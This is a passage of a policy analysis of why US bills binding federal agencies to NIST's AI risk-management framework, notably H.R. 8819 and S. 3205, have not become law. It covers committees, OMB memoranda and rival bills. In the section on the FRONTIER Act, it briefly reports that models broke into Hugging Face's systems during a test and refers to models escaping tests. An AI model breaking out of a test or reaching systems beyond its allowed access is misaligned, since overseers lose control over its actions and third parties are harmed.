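But NIST would then have to make decisions that it avoided in the framework. A minimum requirement can be a procedure, such as measuring error rates by age, or a limit, such as the largest acceptable gap in those rates between age groups. NIST could probably write procedural requirements for many federal uses of AI at once. But a limit that suits benefits screening might make no sense for a translation tool, and agencies would need to agree on how much error is tolerable. If NIST wrote only procedural requirements, two agencies could still reach opposite decisions about the same tool.

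Requiring the standard to be consistent with the framework would give NIST little guidance on these choices, because the framework is flexible enough that either a strict or a lenient standard could be consistent with it.

The task force had wanted Congress to support "additional voluntary guidance and resources" for agencies, such as a profile of the framework for specific federal systems. H.R. 8819 goes further by offering a way to make standards binding, but it does less on profiles. It would require NIST to provide guidelines for developing them, but not to write one for any particular federal use. A profile for benefits screening would be a good place to set an acceptable number of wrongly flagged claims.

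### Other bills with the same idea

Lieu had already proposed this design in August 2025, in an amendment to the annual defence bill for fiscal 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025) would also have had NIST write standards and submit them under section 11331. The amendment evidently did not become law, since H.R. 8819 would add a section with the same number and most of the same content.

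The earlier text was firmer in several places. It gave NIST 90 days after the study of existing standards to start work on its own testing standards, and required NIST to advise each agency head on managing the risks of AI purchases. It kept the profiles for small businesses. It also required standards that enable conformity assessment, without the qualifier "to the extent practicable". The 2026 bill dropped or softened all of these provisions and added the duty to consult OMB.

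The defence bill is an attractive vehicle because Congress passes one every year, and the law that ordered the framework was part of one. Lieu proposed another amendment in June 2026, this time to the fiscal 2027 bill, H.R. 8800. In July the House Rules Committee allowed members to offer only the amendments it had listed. House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* lists the amendments mostly alphabetically by sponsor, and goes from Liccardo to Lucas with no entry for Lieu. His amendment therefore appears never to have reached the House floor.

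The House did adopt other amendments on AI, including one that directs the Defense Department to issue voluntary guidance to its AI contractors on insider threats and espionage. Nunn got eight amendments into the bill, on subjects from blockchain to Taiwan, but none concerned the NIST framework.

The last bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), is a much larger package that Lieu and Obernolte introduced on 27 April 2026. It combines more than 20 bipartisan proposals, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Advance American Leadership* (2026). Section 301 has the same heading as Lieu's 2025 amendment, "Federal standards for artificial intelligence". This suggests a common origin but does not establish that the wording is the same. In their summary, the sponsors promise only to promote "consistent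 adoption of risk-management frameworks", which is weaker than a mandate.

The package and H.R. 8819 also have a minor numbering conflict. Both would add a "section 5304" to the same law, but the package uses that section to establish NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. If section 301 also adds standards to that law, they will need a different section number. The more important difference is that the package would authorise $10 million for the centre in fiscal 2027, about a tenth of what Obernolte has said it needs each year, while H.R. 8819 authorises nothing for the standards.

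PYMNTS's *Bipartisan Pair of Lawmakers Introduce Omnibus AI Bill* (2026) described the package as "something of a placeholder" until the next Congress meets in January 2027. Several House committees would have to approve their parts of it, and little time remained on the 2026 calendar.

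## Why the bill has not become law

### The committee record

The Senate sent S. 3205 to its Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs on 2 November 2023, the day Moran introduced it. The U.S. Senate record lists no action after that. Warner remained the only cosponsor, and neither he nor Moran sat on the committee.

The House sent H.R. 6936 to its Oversight and Science committees. LegiScan lists no action after 10 January 2024, the day the bill was introduced. The Science Committee approved nine AI bills that September (*Science Committee Passes Nine Bills to Support the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence*), but H.R. 6936 was evidently not one of them. Both bills lapsed when that Congress ended on 3 January 2025.

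H.R. 8819 went only to the Science Committee, so it needs one committee's approval instead of two. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed it as "Introduced" on 3 August 2026. That label is weak evidence that the committee had not approved the bill, because the law firm also applied it to bills the committee had approved in June. But the committee did not take up H.R. 8819 at its June or July markups (meetings to amend and vote on bills), and there is no sign that it has acted since. Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

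Moran and Warner do not appear to have reintroduced their version. Steptoe's tracker, which lists House and Senate versions of a bill together, shows no Senate companion for H.R. 8819. Warner announced a large package of AI bills in July 2026, which PYMNTS's *Top Democrat Unveils Broad AI Agenda With Focus on Financial Risk* (2026) covered. The announcement, Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda*, does not mention the NIST framework. Warner did promise to reintroduce an older bill on AI in financial markets.

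Warner's new package of bills suggests that his priorities have changed more than his methods. One bill would have NIST lead the testing of AI models and would bar agencies from buying systems that can generate child sexual abuse material. Like S. 3205, it relies on NIST's expertise and the government's buying power, but it targets a specific harm. Another bill would require developers to put the most advanced models through secure testing before deployment.

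Most AI bills fail, so this one's failure is unsurprising. Steptoe's tracker covers well over 100 bills and lists only one as enacted, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which concerns sexual images published without consent. The tracker is selective, and some AI provisions become law as part of the annual defence bill. But a bill still needs a committee chair or party leader who wants to advance it, and this one seems never to have had that support.

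### The June 2026 markup

The Science Committee had an obvious opportunity to take up H.R. 8819 on 25 June 2026, when it considered ten bills, nearly all about AI. H.R. 8819 was not among the ten named in *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement at Full Committee Markup* (Lofgren, 2026). The committee approved all ten, eight unanimously and two with a single vote against.

Six of the ten bills have higher numbers than H.R. 8819, which means members introduced them later, so the bill's late introduction does not explain its absence. H.R. 8819 also has sponsors from both parties, and the committee was approving bipartisan bills, so partisanship is not a good explanation either.

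The content of the approved bills offers a better clue, because none of the ten would set up a route to binding AI standards for agencies, as H.R. 8819 would. The House Science Committee summary describes NIST's part in several of them as voluntary. One would have NIST write voluntary guidelines to help agencies prepare their data for training AI models. Another would create voluntary templates for documenting models, and a third a voluntary programme for reporting flaws in AI systems. This is consistent with a committee that is more comfortable with NIST giving advice than issuing mandates. But the committee did not explain its choices, and it may simply have put its own members' bills first.

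Part of H.R. 8819 could still become law through one of these bills. H.R. 8893, which Beyer also sponsors, directs NIST to support standards for detecting AI-generated content and disclosing its origin. That overlaps with the synthetic-content provisions in H.R. 8819, although H.R. 8893 is aimed more at consumers than at agencies.

The committee also left open how much money NIST should get for AI work. It approved Obernolte's CAISI bill, which would authorise $20 million a year for the centre through 2032. Obernolte called that "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, a Texas Republican, supported a higher figure but wanted to settle it later. Members unsure how to pay for NIST's existing AI work had a practical reason to avoid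 asking it to write new standards.

### Rivals in the same committees

In the previous Congress, the committees that held the bill had chairs with their own plans for federal AI.

| Bill | Lead sponsors | Committee | How far it got |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 3205 | Moran, Warner | Senate Homeland Security | Referred in November 2023 |
| S. 4495, PREPARED for AI Act | Peters, Tillis | Senate Homeland Security | Committee approved it in July 2024 |
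| S. 3312 | Thune, Klobuchar | Senate Commerce | Committee approved it in July 2024 |
| H.R. 6936 | Lieu, Nunn, Beyer, Molinaro | House Oversight and House Science | Referred in January 2024 |
| H.R. 7532 | Comer | House Oversight | Committee approved it in March 2024 |

Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, chaired the Senate committee that held S. 3205. In June 2024 he and Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, introduced the PREPARED for AI Act, which overlapped with much of S. 3205. Unlike S. 3205, it would have required agencies to classify the risks of an AI system before buying or using it, and would have banned a few uses outright, such as scoring people on their social behaviour. Agencies would also have had to put safety and security terms in their contracts.

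The House Oversight Committee also advanced a different bill. Its chairman, James Comer, a Kentucky Republican, introduced H.R. 7532 on 5 March 2024, and the committee approved it two days later. By then, H.R. 6936 had been with the committee for almost two months. Congress Docket's *Federal A.I. Governance and Transparency Act of 2024* (2024) shows that Comer's bill reached the House calendar on 18 December, about two weeks before the Congress ended.

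S. 3312, by John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, competed less directly with the bill. Most of it concerned private companies, which would have had to report on high-impact AI systems and certify the riskiest ones. But it would also have required NIST to recommend safeguards for agencies' use of high-impact AI, and OMB to put them into effect.

Competition from rival bills is the best-supported explanation for the first two bills' failure. The committee votes for the rivals are on record, and a chair who has written a bill on a subject has little reason to give committee time to someone else's. This motive is still an inference. All three rivals won committee approval but none became law, so S. 3205 might have failed on the Senate floor even if Peters had championed it.

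### What executive rules already require

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, three days before Moran introduced S. 3205. The order required OMB to set minimum practices for agencies' use of AI that affects people's rights or safety. OMB was to draw on the NIST framework, where appropriate, and on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.

OMB issued the practices in memorandum M-24-10 in March 2024. Every agency had to appoint a chief AI officer and keep an inventory of its AI uses. From 1 December 2024, an agency without a waiver or extension had to follow the minimum practices or stop using the system. The benefits agency would have had to assess the claims tool's likely effects, test it in realistic conditions, get an independent evaluation, look for disparities between groups of claimants, and monitor it in use. The memorandum mentioned the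 NIST framework only to encourage agencies to adopt further good practices from it.

A second memorandum, M-24-18, followed in September 2024 and covered purchasing. It told agencies to obtain enough information from vendors to carry out the minimum practices, and to control how vendors used government data. It did not require vendors to follow the framework. Its rules applied to invitations to bid issued from 23 March 2025.

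By then Biden had left office. President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025 and, three days later, ordered OMB to revise both memoranda. OMB replaced them with M-25-21 and M-25-22 on 3 April, eleven days after the Biden purchasing rules began to apply to new contract solicitations.

The replacements kept much of the old structure. M-25-21 applies to "high-impact" AI, which would probably include the claims tool because its output affects access to benefits. Agencies had until April 2026 to adopt its minimum practices, which require them to test such systems before deployment, assess their impact, monitor them, train their operators, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal. A chief AI officer can waive a requirement. M-25-21 drops the explicit duty to look for disparities between demographic groups, so the benefits agency would no longer clearly have to compare the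 tool's errors for older and younger claimants.

M-25-22 has governed new purchases since about the start of October 2025. Contracts must bar vendors from training their models on an agency's non-public data without the agency's consent, make it easier to change suppliers, and let the agency monitor how the product performs. Like M-25-21, M-25-22 does not require anyone to follow the NIST framework.

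In December 2025, OMB issued memorandum M-26-04, which directs agencies to buy only large language models that meet two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Agencies enforce these principles through contract terms, much as S. 3205 proposed, but the administration chose the principles without asking Congress.

For a system like the claims tool, these rules are in some ways stricter than S. 3205. They list what the agency has to do, whereas the bill would leave that to guidance that nobody has written. A legislator could reasonably have concluded in 2024 that OMB was already dealing with the worst risks. The bill would still go further, since it covers all of an agency's AI and would not let a chief AI officer waive the requirements. It would also add the vendor attestations, the access for testing and the audit study, and only Congress could cancel the basic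 duty. H.R. 8819 would add less at first, because it creates no immediate duty for agencies.

The case for putting the rules in statute is mixed. M-24-10 lasted about a year, which supports R Street's point that executive rules are easy to undo, but its requirements for testing, impact assessment and monitoring survived a change of president. The AI in Government Act of 2020 also requires OMB to issue and update guidance on agencies' use of AI, so some guidance would exist under any administration, though its content can change. The requirement to compare errors between groups disappeared in 2025. A statute that named this comparison would have preserved it, but neither version of the bill names it. Both refer to the NIST framework, which the administration can revise.

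Executive action probably reduced demand for a statute, but there is little direct evidence that it stopped the bill. The sponsors introduced S. 3205 knowing about Biden's order, and Okta endorsed the bill because it would reinforce that order. If the order had been the main obstacle, revoking it should have quickly revived interest. Lieu waited seven months before trying again with an amendment to the defence bill, and Moran and Warner seem not to have tried again. OMB's replacement memoranda may have made a statute less urgent again, or the senators may have turned to other problems.

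### The changed politics of the framework

When the sponsors introduced the first bills, members of both parties could easily support the framework because Congress had ordered it during Trump's first term and NIST had published it under Biden. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 made the framework a political document by ordering NIST to remove its references to diversity and other contested subjects.

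This could discourage support from both parties. Some Republicans may not want to bind agencies to the 2023 text while their president wants it changed, and some Democrats may not want to bind agencies to a revision they haven't seen. S. 3205 would make the problem worse, because it would bind agencies to whatever NIST writes next.

NIST has continued to build on the framework while revising it. Besides the April 2026 concept note on critical infrastructure, it published a draft in December 2025 that applies its separate Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The Action Plan also called for NIST to publish guidelines that agencies could use to evaluate AI systems for their own missions, which is part of what the bill's sponsors wanted.

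The political explanation is plausible but weaker than the others. Nunn, a Republican, sponsored the bill again ten months after the Action Plan came out, and the Science Committee approved bills giving NIST new AI work, most of them without dissent. The first two bills had also stalled long before the plan. At most, the dispute over the framework's text made a difficult bill slightly harder to pass in 2026. It may also have made H.R. 8819's design more attractive, since members could support new standards without endorsing every passage of the framework.

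### Frontier models and state law

By 2026, Congress was mostly debating other questions about AI, including whether federal law should override state law. The Senate had voted 99–1 in 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. When Congress also left the moratorium out of the 2026 defence bill, Trump pursued the same goal through executive action, according to Legis1's *This Week in AI on Capitol Hill*. The White House then released a national framework for overriding state laws, as Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* reported in the spring. In June, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a three-year override as part of a larger package (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*).

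H.R. 8819 would not change state law, so in principle it could pass while the argument over state AI laws continues. But the same few members work on all of these bills. Beyer sponsors a bill to repeal Trump's order on state AI laws, and Obernolte is Lieu's partner on the American Leadership in AI Act.

The other question was how to control the most advanced models. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records a bill of 23 July that would create federal oversight of them. Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that in August one of the bill's supporters, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add rules on containing models and hoped for a markup in September. His immediate reason was that, during a test, OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which had endorsed the 2023 bill.

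In mid-September, Beyer, Lieu and eight other representatives asked House leaders to take up AI legislation immediately. They warned in a letter that Congress "may not receive another warning shot" (quoted in FedScoop, *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*, 2026). Trump had just called fears about AI a "hoax", and the House was about to leave for a recess lasting through the midterm elections. In the Senate, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026).

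Floor time was short, and H.R. 8819, a bill about how a benefits agency checks its software, could not attract as much attention as one about models escaping from tests. Two of its three sponsors signed the September letter, so even they were using some of their influence on the more urgent cause. None of this shows that anyone set the bill aside to make room for a frontier bill.

### Prospects in the next Congress

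Any bill that has not passed before the new Congress opens in January 2027 must be reintroduced. Democrats won control of both houses in the November elections, so they will choose the committee chairs. That should help a bill whose main House sponsors are Democrats. Peters and Tillis, the two main advocates of the PREPARED for AI Act, are leaving the Senate, which leaves room for another bill on agencies' use of AI.

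Democrats may have other priorities. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that the party's senior member on the Senate Commerce Committee has published a framework for "catastrophic" AI risks, and that a House Democrat has drafted a bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. Either would take time that the committees could spend on federal purchasing.

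Trump would also have to sign the bill, or two-thirds of each house would have to override his veto. He remained opposed to regulating AI in September, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). H.R. 8819 might be easier for him to accept than most AI bills, because it regulates the government and its contractors and lets his Secretary of Commerce decide which standards are binding. S. 3205 would constrain his administration more and probably meet more resistance.

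The bill probably has its best chance of passing as part of a larger bill, such as a defence bill or a general AI package. Negotiators would lose little politically by including it, but they could drop it just as easily. The June markup suggests that they might settle for voluntary standards, which would leave agencies about as free to ignore the framework as they are now.
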